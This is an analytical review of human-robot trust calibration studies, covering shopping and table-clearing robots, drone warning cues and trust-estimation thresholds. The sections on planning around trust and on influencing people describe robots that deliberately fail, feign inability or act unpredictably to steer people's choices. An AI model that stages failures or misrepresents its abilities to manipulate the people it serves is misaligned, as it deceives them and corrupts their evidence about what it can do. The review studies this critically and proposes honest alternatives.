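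The laboratory published its planning program as clear-nus' *TICC-MCP*. The program builds a tree of possible robot actions and human responses and searches it by sampling. In one simulated set-up, it uses between 5,000 and 50,000 samples to plan for ten possible shopping lists and five types of item. For every type of item, one of the simulated partners always succeeds, and the other succeeds at most 10% of the time. Knowing who can do what is therefore much more valuable to this team than it would be to two partners who could both pick up nearly everything.

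### Shopping with a Fetch robot

Lee, Fong and colleagues also tested the method with people and a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. They recruited 28 people and analysed the results of 24. Each person shopped with the robot for five rounds, and the researchers set the success rates in advance. To show that it couldn't pick something up, the robot hovered its hand over the item.

Over the last three rounds, teams earned significantly more with the TICC-POMDP than with the comparison robot (p = 0.002). People also reported trusting it more (p = 0.037). Three other survey items showed no significant difference. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, so the result for trust is weak.

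An advantage in the later rounds makes sense if the partners spend the early rounds learning about each other. But the combined figure leaves out the first two rounds, when gestures are most likely to slow the team down, so it can't show by itself whether the benefits of the teaching outweighed the lost time within five rounds.

The comparison robot makes the result harder to interpret, because it lacked both the ability models and the calibration reward. The TICC-POMDP robot could have done better in at least two ways:

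- It could have learned what the *person* was unable to pick up, recognised more of the items they wanted, and fetched those. The person's beliefs about the robot wouldn't have had to change at all.
- It could have taught the person what the *robot* was unable to pick up, so that they fetched those items themselves.

Only the second would be evidence that the robot corrected people's misjudgements. To separate the two, the experiment needed a third robot with the ability models but no calibration reward. The clear-nus code doesn't include this version either, only the full method and a standard planner "without capability models". A robot without the reward might still hover over an item, because Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot taught people solely to raise the team's score. Comparing this third robot with the full method would show how much the reward adds to such teaching.

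My guess is that much of the gain came from the ability models. A robot that takes a person's ability for granted can misread their whole shopping list, whereas a person who overestimates the robot can discover the mistake when an item never arrives. But the experiment is consistent with either explanation.

A rise in overall trust can't directly measure what the hovering gesture taught people about the robot, because the gesture should lower their estimate of the robot for the items it can't pick up. People may have trusted the robot more because it was open about its limits, or because their team was winning. It would be better to ask people to estimate the robot's chance of success with each item before and after the five rounds, then compare their answers with the rates the researchers had set.

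### Do people keep count?

The calibration reward depends on the robot's model of the person, so the robot can earn it without making the person's beliefs more accurate. Several experiments have tested whether people's beliefs follow counts of their experiences.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this most directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. Participants estimated its accuracy after every answer. Before each task, they predicted how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. The researchers used these predictions to work out how large each person's starting counts were.

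People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own starting counts implied (a ratio of 0.52). If the shoppers also adjusted only half as far, two signals of inability would lower the believed success rate from 0.5 to 0.375 instead of 0.25. The robot would overestimate the overlap as 0.75 when it was actually 0.625, and might stop signalling too soon.

Many people didn't fit the model well enough for this test. Under the strictest checks, Biswas and colleagues could use only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials, partly because some people's predictions were inconsistent with any set of counts. Looser checks kept more of the data and gave much the same ratio.

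People may also start with far larger counts than one and one. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) asked 130 people to rate their trust in an automated threat detector after each of 100 trials. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time. The researchers fitted starting counts and separate weights for a success and a failure to each person, and sorted people into three groups.

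The model closely fit the trust ratings of the largest group, which had 91 people. Their average starting counts were about 232 successes and 128 failures, and each failure added 1.88 to the failure count. At these averages, two failures lower predicted trust only from 0.644 to 0.637. Another 25 people, the "disbelievers", started with low trust and gave failures about 15 times the weight of successes. For them, 70 successes and 30 failures would lower predicted trust from 0.18 to 0.16. The ratings of the remaining 14, the "oscillators", fluctuated in ways the model couldn't predict. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three types in a task with a robot.

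These were ratings of trust in a detector, not estimates of a success rate, and someone who has just met a shopping robot may hold their first impression less firmly. Still, two gestures might be enough to change one person's mind but not another's, so a robot that gives everyone the same starting counts will misjudge many of them.

### Order, kind and similarity

People's judgments of a robot's competence depend on the order in which they see its successes and failures, not just on how many there are. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot arm collecting furniture parts. The arm succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. People who saw the failures last later rated its competence 2.01 out of 7, compared with 2.93 for those who saw them first and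 2.88 for those who saw them in the middle. Trust in the robot followed the same pattern.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that people's trust rose more when the table-clearing robot succeeded early. A model that counts successes and failures predicts this, even though it looks like the opposite bias. If the counts start at one success and one failure, a first success raises the estimated chance of success by 0.17, and a second raises it by only 0.08. The order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final estimate, however. The model therefore can't explain Luebbers and colleagues' result, because their participants had seen the same evidence by the end.

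People also judge some failures more harshly than others. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people bet on either a robot or a coin toss. The robot's task was to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Each bet was combined with the person's confidence in it to give a score from −5 to 5. The average score fell by 3.40 after the robot fumbled the bottle and by 2.46 after it froze. It rose by 0.19 after the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of viewers thought the robot had done the task. The overall difference between failures narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

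When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people's bets did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only a success. Under experience counts, the first case is one failure and one success, which would leave a belief of 0.5 unchanged. But the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups, because each had only about 30 people. The score rose by just 0.23 after a failure and a success, compared with 1.31 after a success alone.

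If people learn different things from a fumble and a thermos in the trash, they probably learn something else from a hovering hand. Someone who understands the gesture as "I can never pick this up" should change their estimate of the robot's ability much more than after one failure. Someone who thinks the robot is hesitating, or recommending the item, may change their estimate in the wrong direction.

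People also apply what they learn about one task to others, whereas the TICC-POMDP keeps separate counts for each action. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), one participant who had seen a robot move a plastic bottle trusted it with a can because the shapes were similar. Another did not trust the robot with a task that resembled two it had just failed. People may also generalize more than the similarity between tasks justifies. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried beliefs between unrelated tasks, and a final estimate 10 points higher on one task predicted a starting estimate about 3 points higher on the next.

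A shopper who sees the robot hover over one bottle may therefore give up on a similar bottle that the robot could have lifted. The robot would be rewarded for correcting overtrust in its ability to lift the first bottle, but its counts for the second wouldn't change, so it wouldn't register the undertrust it had caused.

### When the robot is wrong about itself

The calibration reward compares the person's belief with the robot's own figure for its success rate. That figure was right in the Fetch experiment because the researchers had set it. Nikolaidis and colleagues also gave their robot the true payoffs. A robot in a real shop would have to estimate its success rates, perhaps from very few attempts. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives an example in which a robot's estimated success rate for moving a Coke can to a basket is three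 in five. A robot with a true success rate of 30% would get an estimate at least that high 16% of the time if the estimate came from five attempts.

An error in this figure can make the reward favor actions that mislead the person. Suppose a faulty sensor causes the robot to classify an item as impossible to lift, although the robot could lift it every time. The robot hovers over the item twice, and the person's believed success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The robot calculates that the overlap has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, but it has actually fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, and the person now fetches an item they could have left to the robot. Because the robot no longer attempts that item, neither is likely to discover the mistake.

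## Planning around a person's trust, including failing on purpose

The robot arm in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing study tracks a person's overall trust as a single number, not what they believe about each of its actions, and plans to earn the team as many points as possible. When people trust it too little, it starts with objects they are happy to let it handle. When they trust it too much, its best plan in simulation is to fail on purpose with the plastic bottles. This makes people more careful about letting it handle the wine glass, but gives them false evidence about how well it handles bottles.

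### Trust as a hidden number

A robot arm clears a table of three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves. Chen and colleagues model trust as the hidden state in a POMDP, which they call the *trust-POMDP*. The arm keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities when the person steps in or holds back.

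To do this, it needs to predict how trust changes and how trust affects people's choices. The researchers fitted both predictions to data from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the arm and rated their trust after each object. In the model of change,

next trust = α × current trust + β + random variation,

with a separate α and β for each outcome, such as a success with the can. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it most when it was high. Some invented coefficients show how the formula produces this. If a success gives 0.8 × trust + 1.4 and a failure gives 0.6 × trust + 0.6, someone at 6 rises to 6.2 or falls to 4.2, while someone at 3 rises to 3.8 or falls to 2.4.

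In the model of choice, trust determines b, the person's estimate of the arm's chance of success with an object. The probability that they let it continue is

1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure).

With the rewards given earlier (1 or 0 for a bottle, 2 or −4 for the can, 3 or −9 for the glass), two people would behave as follows:

| Object | Lets the arm continue if b = 0.6 | Lets the arm continue if b = 0.9 |
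|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 65% | 71% |
| Can | 40% | 80% |
| Glass | 14% | 86% |

Trust therefore hardly affects what people do about a bottle but largely decides what they do about the glass.

The evidence for including trust in the model of choice is weak. Including it improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.40 to −153.37, but added at least three parameters. A common rule of thumb requires an improvement of 1 for each added parameter, so the gain of 3.03 is barely enough at best.

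### Why the arm starts with the bottles

Suppose the arm never fails, and a newcomer's estimate would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 as they watched it work. The glass has an expected value of 0.14 × 3, or about 0.4 points, if the arm starts with it, and about 2.6 points if the arm leaves it until last. A bottle is worth about 0.65 points at the start and 0.71 at the end, so the arm loses very little by using the bottles to build trust.

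Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. They tested 201 people online and 20 with a real arm, which succeeded every time. Teams with the trust-POMDP earned significantly more in both experiments (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004). Online, people stopped the arm 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. Nobody stopped the real arm at the can, and people stopped it 71% less often at the glass.

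Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The advantage came from attempting the glass after trust had risen, so the robot improved reliance without becoming better liked. But because the arm never failed, people were always right to let it continue, and a robot that just encouraged people to rely on it would have passed the same test. A fixed rule of taking the least risky objects first might also have done as well as the planner, but neither experiment tested such a rule.

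### Failing at the bottles to protect the glass

The simulated arm described earlier drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should take the glass. If the arm can't fail deliberately, its best plan is to start with the glass, because people are most likely to stop it when they haven't yet seen it succeed.

Chen and colleagues next allowed the arm to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The arm now reaches for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person stops it, it infers that trust is already low and reaches for the glass. If they let it continue, it deliberately fails at the bottles and leaves the glass until last, by which time the person will probably step in.

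The table above suggests why the can makes a good test. If the two people in the table are equally likely, seeing someone let the arm take a bottle raises the probability that they are the more trusting one from 50% to only 52%. Seeing them let it take the can raises the probability to 67%. The glass would raise it to 86%, but testing with the glass could lose 9 points.

The lower reward for bottles also makes it easier to justify failing on purpose. Failing at all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the arm take the glass. At the original reward, the arm would give up as much as 3 points, and failing would have to lower that likelihood by at least 38 percentage points.

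Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only in simulation, not on people. It beat the trust-maximising strategy, but they don't report a score for the same arm without staged failures. The planner was free to avoid these failures, so they presumably helped in the simulation, though we don't know how much.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

A robot can lower a person's trust with few failures if one failure changes trust more than one success does. This was true for most people with Guo and Yang's drones and Chung and Yang's threat detector. Violette and colleagues' betting study also suggests this, as the robot's perceived reliability score fell by an average of 1.64 across the five kinds of failure and rose by 1.12 across the videos that included a success.

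Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a meta-analysis in which failures affected trust about 1.5 times as much as successes. The figure needs checking, because Kalluri gives two different counts of the studies behind it.

The difference between the effects of failure and success also depends on how much a person trusts the robot at the start. With the invented coefficients above, a trusting person's trust falls 1.8 points after a failure and rises 0.2 after a success, while a distrustful person's falls 0.6 and rises 0.8. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone already near the top has little room to rise.

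Trust can also recover quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of Violette and colleagues' participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those who had first seen a failure still scored the robot lower than the others did (3.88 against 4.58), but higher than they had before seeing any video. In Kalluri's simulation, a single failure had a larger effect on trust than a single success, but losses over a whole run were only 0.07 to 0.55 times the gains because the simulated teams kept repairing trust. A staged failure may therefore protect a glass that comes next but do little to protect one that comes after several successes.

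### From a bottle to a glass

Both of the arm's tactics assume that people will judge how it will handle the glass by how it handles a bottle. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, by several of the same researchers, tested how far trust carries over from one task to another. The 32 participants rated how much they trusted a household robot or a simulated self-driving car to do three tasks. They then watched it succeed at two other tasks, or fail at both, and rated their trust again.

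Trust carried over mostly between tasks of the same kind. After people watched the household robot attempt one task, their trust in it for that task and for a similar one differed by only 0.28 points on a 7-point scale. For a different kind of task, such as navigating instead of picking things up, the difference was 1.78 points.

Success at a hard task also made people trust the robot with easier ones, but not the other way round. Among people who saw the car succeed, the gap was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. Starting with the bottles therefore relies on trust carrying over from easy tasks to hard ones, which is the weaker effect, although Chen and colleagues' participants did become more willing to let the arm take the glass.

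Distrust seemed to spread the other way, from easy tasks to hard ones, but the result was not statistically significant. One participant reasoned that if a robot couldn't get around a stationary object, it wouldn't be able to follow a moving one. If people generally think like this, a robot can effectively get them to protect a glass by fumbling a bottle on purpose.

But the trust lost over the glass also affects other tasks. The simulated arm is good with bottles and bad with glasses, and a single number for trust can't represent that. General trust correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like the one people had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in another kind of task. Xie and colleagues found that people also carry over their beliefs about a robot's capability and its intentions separately, so a failure that looks deliberate could change what they think it intends.

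### A robot that gets people to do more

Chen and colleagues' robot arm has the same goal as its partner. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) considers a robot whose goal may differ from the person's. The robot knows the person's goal, but the person has to infer the robot's from its actions.

In their main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each gets a point for every plate on the table but pays a cost for carrying, equal to a constant times the square of the number of plates carried in a round. The constant is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. Losey and Sadigh compare several strategies, two of which they later tested on people:

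- With the *Nash* strategy, the robot acts as if the person already knew how costly it finds carrying. It brings two plates in each round and the person brings none, so the robot earns 2.4 and the person 4.
- With the *Trust* strategy, the robot assumes that the person takes its actions at face value. It brings one plate and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two, so the robot earns 2.8 and the person 2.

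The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. The robot has deliberately made the person undertrust it, and they now think it can't carry two plates. In one version, people have good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot. Someone who also realises the robot may be trying to influence them isn't fooled, and the robot carries all four plates.

Steering doesn't always leave the person worse off. In another simulation, the pair push a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulls it the wrong way. The person takes this to mean that moving the table is a low priority for the robot, and so does more of the work. Both end up with lower total costs than under the Nash strategy.

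Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart, which a virtual robot also pushed. The robot's goal was to keep people involved as well as to keep the pendulum upright, as it might be in rehabilitation, where too much help can stop patients from making an effort. The robot always helped to balance the pendulum under the Nash strategy, but began by unbalancing it under the Trust strategy.

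Unbalancing the pendulum significantly increased the share of time that people spent controlling it (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. People may have spent more time controlling it only because it was falling. The survey gives some evidence that their beliefs changed too. Agreement that the robot aimed to keep the pendulum upright, and shared their objective, fell from 5.60 to 3.45 out of 7. They were partly right, since the robot had another objective, but they were wrong if they thought balance was not one of its objectives. Yet they felt they understood its objectives almost as well as before (5.05 against 5.45, not a significant difference).

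### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

A robot that sacrifices something to change a person's mind ends up worse off if their mind doesn't change. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who never learned from the robot, pulling the table backwards was wasted effort, and the Trust strategy could do worse than the Nash one. They recommend that a robot assume people learn quickly when it is uncertain, because it will then make fewer of these sacrifices.

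The table-clearing arm could misread people in a similar way. If the two types of people in the earlier table are equally common, a third of those who let the arm take the can will be the less trusting type. The arm would fail at three bottles in front of them, even though they already had an 86% chance of stopping it at the glass.

People also respond differently to a robot as they get to know it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down, for example by moving into their lane. It succeeded at first, but by the end people yielded less often or found ways around it. The simulator drivers had practised until they scored like experts, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change.

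*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) found that robots kept their influence over people longer when they purposely made their actions harder to predict. Unpredictability would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to correct misjudgements, since people can't rely on it appropriately if they can't tell what it will do.

### Is it manipulation?

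The objection to a staged failure is that it changes someone's behaviour by deceiving them. Chen and colleagues assume that people "will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose", and the tactic wouldn't work on people who did. It can also make someone's beliefs less accurate while improving their decision about the glass, as in this invented example:

| Object | True chance of success | Belief before | Belief after staged failures |
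|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Can | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Glass | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The person now rightly takes the glass. But the three errors total 1.3 instead of 1.0, and next time the person will probably stop the arm from handling the can, which it would have done successfully. By the definition of calibration used here, the staged failures corrected overtrust in one ability but also caused undertrust in two others.

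In its defence, the arm acts for the team, unlike the robot with the plates. The person presumably doesn't want a broken glass, and a bottle left on the table does no harm. The arm also can't speak, which is the reason Chen and colleagues give for communicating through failure. And whatever a robot does influences the people around it. Starting with the bottles also steers the person, but those successes are real, so learning why the arm chose that order would give the person no reason to change what they had concluded. If they learned that the fumbles were staged, they would have to discard them as evidence.

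I find the defence persuasive only when the robot has no honest way to warn people. A good outcome this time doesn't correct the person's false belief, and they never agreed to be misled to get that outcome.

A robot can also mislead people by withholding evidence of what it can do, though this seems more acceptable than faking evidence. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) had 13 people build towers with a robot arm that could lift either any block or only small ones. Teams scored higher when the arm behaved the same way whatever its ability than when it revealed its ability, probably because people could predict what it would do. Participants liked both kinds of behavior about equally. They identified the arm's ability 48% of the time when the arm hid it and 75% of the time when the arm revealed it.

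The 48% could mean that people were guessing, or that nearly all of them thought the arm was the weaker type, which would be correct about half the time because half the arms were weaker. The second possibility would be widespread undertrust. In one of the paper's simulated examples, the person ends up certain that a capable robot is incapable. According to the mathematical analysis, hiding ability is the better choice mainly when the partners have little time together or the person learns slowly, which is when teaching has the least time to help.

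### If people find out

Nobody seems to have tested how people react when they learn that a robot failed on purpose. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey never told their participants which arm was hiding its ability. The closest evidence comes from *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), in which a robot handed things over either normally or with playful tricks. People noticed the deception and enjoyed it. They rated the robot as slightly more competent when it played tricks, but also as much less reliable and transparent, and as less ethical, benevolent and safe. People might react worse to a staged failure, which lacks the fun.

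If people discovered that a robot sometimes fails on purpose, its real failures would also be less informative, and the robot would have more trouble warning people about them. In the earlier example of Bayesian updating, one failure lowers a person's estimate of a robot's success rate from 0.75 to 0.66. If the person believes that the robot stages a failure on 30% of tasks, the same failure lowers the estimate only to 0.72.

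### Honest alternatives

The arm could start with the glass, as it did when it couldn't fail deliberately. It could hover over the glass to signal that it can't lift it, as the Fetch robot did with groceries, or warn people through a speaker or printed label that it usually drops glasses. A specific warning would lower people's trust in the arm with glasses without giving them a reason to doubt it with bottles.

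In Chen and colleagues' task, the arm has to keep reaching for objects until the table is clear, so it can't take the simplest option, which is to leave the glass alone. If it could, the person would take the glass for 0 points, and an arm that was reliable with everything else could never finish below zero, whereas the plan with staged failures averaged −1.36.

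## Detecting misjudgement from what people choose and ask

Warnings help people who are misjudging a robot but annoy everyone else. To warn only the people who need it, a robot has to detect who is misjudging it. Chen and colleagues' arm does this with a planner that tracks people's trust. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a much simpler detector, which monitors whether people leave a task to the machine or do it themselves. When their choices look wrong, it gives them a *trust calibration cue*, a signal that they seem to trust the machine too much or too little.

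### Inferring overtrust from a choice

Let A be the machine's true chance of success at a task and M the person's own chance. Let a and m be the person's estimates of these two numbers. Okamura and Yamada define the errors as follows:

- Overtrust: a > m, but M > A. The person thinks the machine is better at the task, but the person is better.
- Undertrust: a < m, but M < A. The person thinks they are better at the task, but the machine is better.

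The detector can't observe a or m, but it assumes that someone who hands over a task thinks the machine is better at it. It then only has to estimate whether A or M is larger, which it can do from the task and the conditions.

This definition excludes harmless errors like the one in the delegation example, so someone who overestimates a drone but is still right to use it gets no cue.

The definition also counts some people as overtrusting a machine that they judge correctly. Suppose someone knows that a drone succeeds half the time. They would succeed 86% of the time themselves but think they would succeed only 40% of the time, so they use the drone. The detector reports overtrust, although they have misjudged their own ability, not the drone's. To reduce this problem, Okamura and Yamada told participants that people succeed at the task about 75% of the time.

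One bad choice may be a slip, so the detector gives a cue after a bad choice only if the person made the same kind of bad choice in at least one of the previous two tasks. If someone wrongly relies on the machine at random with probability q, the chance of a cue on each task is q × (1 − (1 − q)²). This is about 0.38 for someone who wrongly relies on it half the time and 0.02 for someone who does so one time in ten.

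### Four cues in a thunderstorm

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online to look for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect a picture of the road or inspected it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. A thunderstorm then began, and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop.

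One of the five groups got no cues, and the other four each got a different one: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue appeared just after a participant chose automatic inspection, so it could influence only later choices. Okamura and Yamada analysed the 116 people who reached at least 15 checkpoints in time and excluded the other 78, who had flown the drone too far off course.

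| Cue | Manual choices, fine weather | Manual choices, storm | Correct reports, storm | Sensitivity, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 72% | 0.92 |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% | 0.54 |

Sensitivity measures how well the reports distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, where 0 is no better than guessing. The storm figures cover the last six checkpoints.

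People who got no cue hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder and the indicator. Manual inspections increased significantly after all four cues, but only the message led to significantly more inspections than no cue. The message also significantly improved sensitivity (p = 0.04).

The percentage of correct reports did not differ significantly among the groups (p = 0.18), but this may be because the groups were small. During the storm, people who inspected the pictures themselves were right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the drone. Combining these rates predicts 58% correct reports without a cue and 73% with the message. The actual figures were 60% and 72%, so the higher score with the message is about what the extra manual inspections should have produced.

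Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the person's choice, whereas the other cues were only general warnings. But participants had only two buttons, so telling them that one may be a bad idea comes close to telling them to press the other. Nobody asked participants how reliable they thought the drone was, so they may have followed the advice without changing their estimate.

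### Correcting underestimates

In a second experiment, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested the message for both overtrust and undertrust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. Some started in fine weather, when the drone was right 88% of the time, and others in a storm, when it was right 50% of the time.

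Among people who started in fine weather, those who could get the message made 50% of their inspections manually once the storm began, while those who couldn't made 28% manually. This supports the earlier result for overtrust.

The evidence for undertrust is much weaker. When the first storm cleared, manual inspections fell from 45% to 22% with the message and from 46% to 32% without it. Okamura and Yamada count this as a success because only the fall with the message was significant, but that doesn't show that the two falls differed. The 10-point difference between the groups in fine weather is smaller than its standard error of about 11 points.

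Undertrust also reduced accuracy less than overtrust did in this task. In a separate test, people working alone were right 83% of the time in fine weather and 79% in a storm. Refusing the drone's help in fine weather therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while relying on the drone in a storm lowered accuracy by 29.

In his thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, Okamura (2020) extended the method to continuous control. Thirty-two people flew a simulated drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over from its autopilot at any time. The program checked who was in control every 0.12 seconds and treated the person as relying on the autopilot if it had been in control for more than half of the last 12 seconds. The autopilot was better than most people in fine weather and worse in a storm.

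People who could get a message increased their share of manual control from 51% to 74% when the storm began, then reduced it to 48% when the weather cleared. Those without messages hardly changed theirs (67% before the storm, 69% during it). They strayed an average of 3.51 metres from the centre of the course, compared with 2.39 metres for people with messages (p = 0.06). The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, and people steering entirely by hand averaged 3.06. People without messages may therefore have been choosing bad moments to take over, though the study is too small to establish that.

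### Setting a threshold

The testbed *CRiDiT* compares estimates of the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, rather than comparing how well each would do the task. If estimated trust is 0.8, estimated trustworthiness is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1, the gap of 0.2 counts as overtrust. Okamura and Yamada's detector would give a cue in this case only if the person relied on the machine and had a better than 60% chance of succeeding alone.

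A low threshold catches more misjudgements but also interrupts more people who don't need help, because both estimates contain errors. Suppose the error in the estimated gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some people have no true gap, and others overtrust the machine by 0.2:

| Threshold | Needless interruptions when there is no gap | Missed cases when the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
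| 0.05 | 62% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 84% |

The best threshold depends on how common overtrust is and how much harm each kind of error does. If one check in ten involves overtrust and the rest involve no gap, a threshold of 0.1 produces 84 useful interruptions and about 285 needless ones in every 1,000 checks. When three-quarters of the interruptions are needless, people may start ignoring them.

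*CRiDiT* reports a trial of the system with 15 people, who used a chatbot rather than a robot for tasks in hiring, finance or law. With thresholds between 0.06 and 0.08, the system flagged a misjudgement at 103 of 144 steps (72%). A threshold of 0.15 would have reduced this to 49% of steps, and a threshold of 0.3 to 9%. These figures don't show how many misjudgements the system missed or flagged wrongly, because the trial had no independent measure of trust or trustworthiness. A hidden researcher supplied the evidence about the chatbot's performance by hand.

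Some of the misjudgements came from how the developers set the starting values. They set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness to 0.925, its language model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, and all 15 appeared to undertrust the chatbot before they had used it.

The warnings also had little effect. When the system detected overtrust and only displayed advice to check the output, its estimate of the person's trust stayed the same 21 times out of 26. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the person's trust and the machine's score in all six cases of overtrust, but it did so by raising the score. In three of those cases, the person's trust rose too. Improving the machine is a good way to make someone's high opinion of it accurate, but it doesn't show that the system can correct the opinion.

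*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes another way to avoid needless cues. The method, Pred-RC, predicts how likely a person is to rely on a machine with and without a cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue.

### Reliance without trust

These detectors treat reliance as evidence of trust, but people may rely on a machine they think performs badly. In the first drone experiment, participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada expected each checkpoint to take 10 seconds to reach, then 10 seconds to inspect automatically or 15 manually. Reaching and manually inspecting all 22 would have taken 550 seconds, so participants had to leave at least eight inspections to the drone to finish in time.

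Haste probably wasn't the whole explanation. In the second experiment, people had 20 minutes and needed about nine minutes on average. Those who started in fine weather and got no message still left 72% of the inspections to the drone when the storm began. But people may hurry even when they have enough time, because they want to do something else.

A tired person can sensibly rely on a drone even when they would do the task better themselves. Suppose a correct report is worth 1 point and an incorrect one 0. The person would be right 86% of the time, but the effort feels like a loss of 0.4 points, so inspecting the picture is worth 0.46 points to them, while letting the drone do it is worth 0.5. The original detector would classify this choice as overtrust, although the person may know exactly how often the drone is wrong.

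Okamura and Yamada propose handling such cases by comparing the expected value of each choice instead of the chances of success. The robot would then need to know how much the person values their time and effort. It can't easily learn this from the same choices, because a person who relies on the drone may either think highly of it or be tired.

Watching more choices helps a robot detect overestimates only if people's other reasons for relying on it vary from one choice to the next. Suppose 40% of people overestimate a drone and always rely on it, while the rest know its limits and rely on it only when they are in a hurry, which is half the time. The probability that someone overestimates the drone is 57% after they rely on it once and 84% after they do so three times in a row. But if the rest are always in a hurry, they always rely on the drone too, and the probability stays at 40% however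 many choices it watches.

Refusing a robot's help is ambiguous too. *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* describes an earlier system by Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha that lowers its estimate of trust when an operator interrupts a command and raises it when the robot finishes one. If the estimate falls far enough, the robot changes its speed or how much room it leaves around obstacles. The researchers recognise that operators may interrupt because their goals have changed, but assume that this is rare. They tested the system only with simulated operators, and they designed it to increase trust rather than to make trust accurate.

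Frustration can also look like distrust, as Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) point out in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*. They suggest that a robot first predict how its performance and messages will affect a person's trust. If the person then trusts it less than predicted, something else may be wrong, and the robot could leave them alone instead of sending more messages. The researchers have not yet tested this idea.

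### When a cue makes people less accurate

A robot can try to correct overtrust by lowering a person's trust (*trust dampening*) and undertrust by raising it (*trust repair*). De Visser and colleagues (2020) use these terms in a theory of how trust develops in human-robot teams. An apology is a common form of repair, while a robot might dampen trust by admitting that it can't do a task. Either can make people judge the robot less accurately if the robot uses it at the wrong time.

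Perkins and colleagues give an example in preliminary results from an online search-and-rescue game. In each of ten rounds, players decided whether to accept a robot's finds before seeing whether they would gain or lose points. One robot gained points in every round, but after the third it said it would have trouble identifying targets. The number of players who accepted its finds dropped from 23 to 13. Another robot lost points in every round, but apologised and promised to improve. The number who accepted its finds rose from 10 to 18.

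Both messages changed reliance in the intended direction but led people to make worse decisions, and players began ignoring them after about two rounds. A change in reliance after a cue therefore shows that the cue influenced people, but not that it made their beliefs more accurate. The drone experiments provide better evidence because the cues led people towards the more reliable choice, but that was possible only because the researchers already knew which choice was better.

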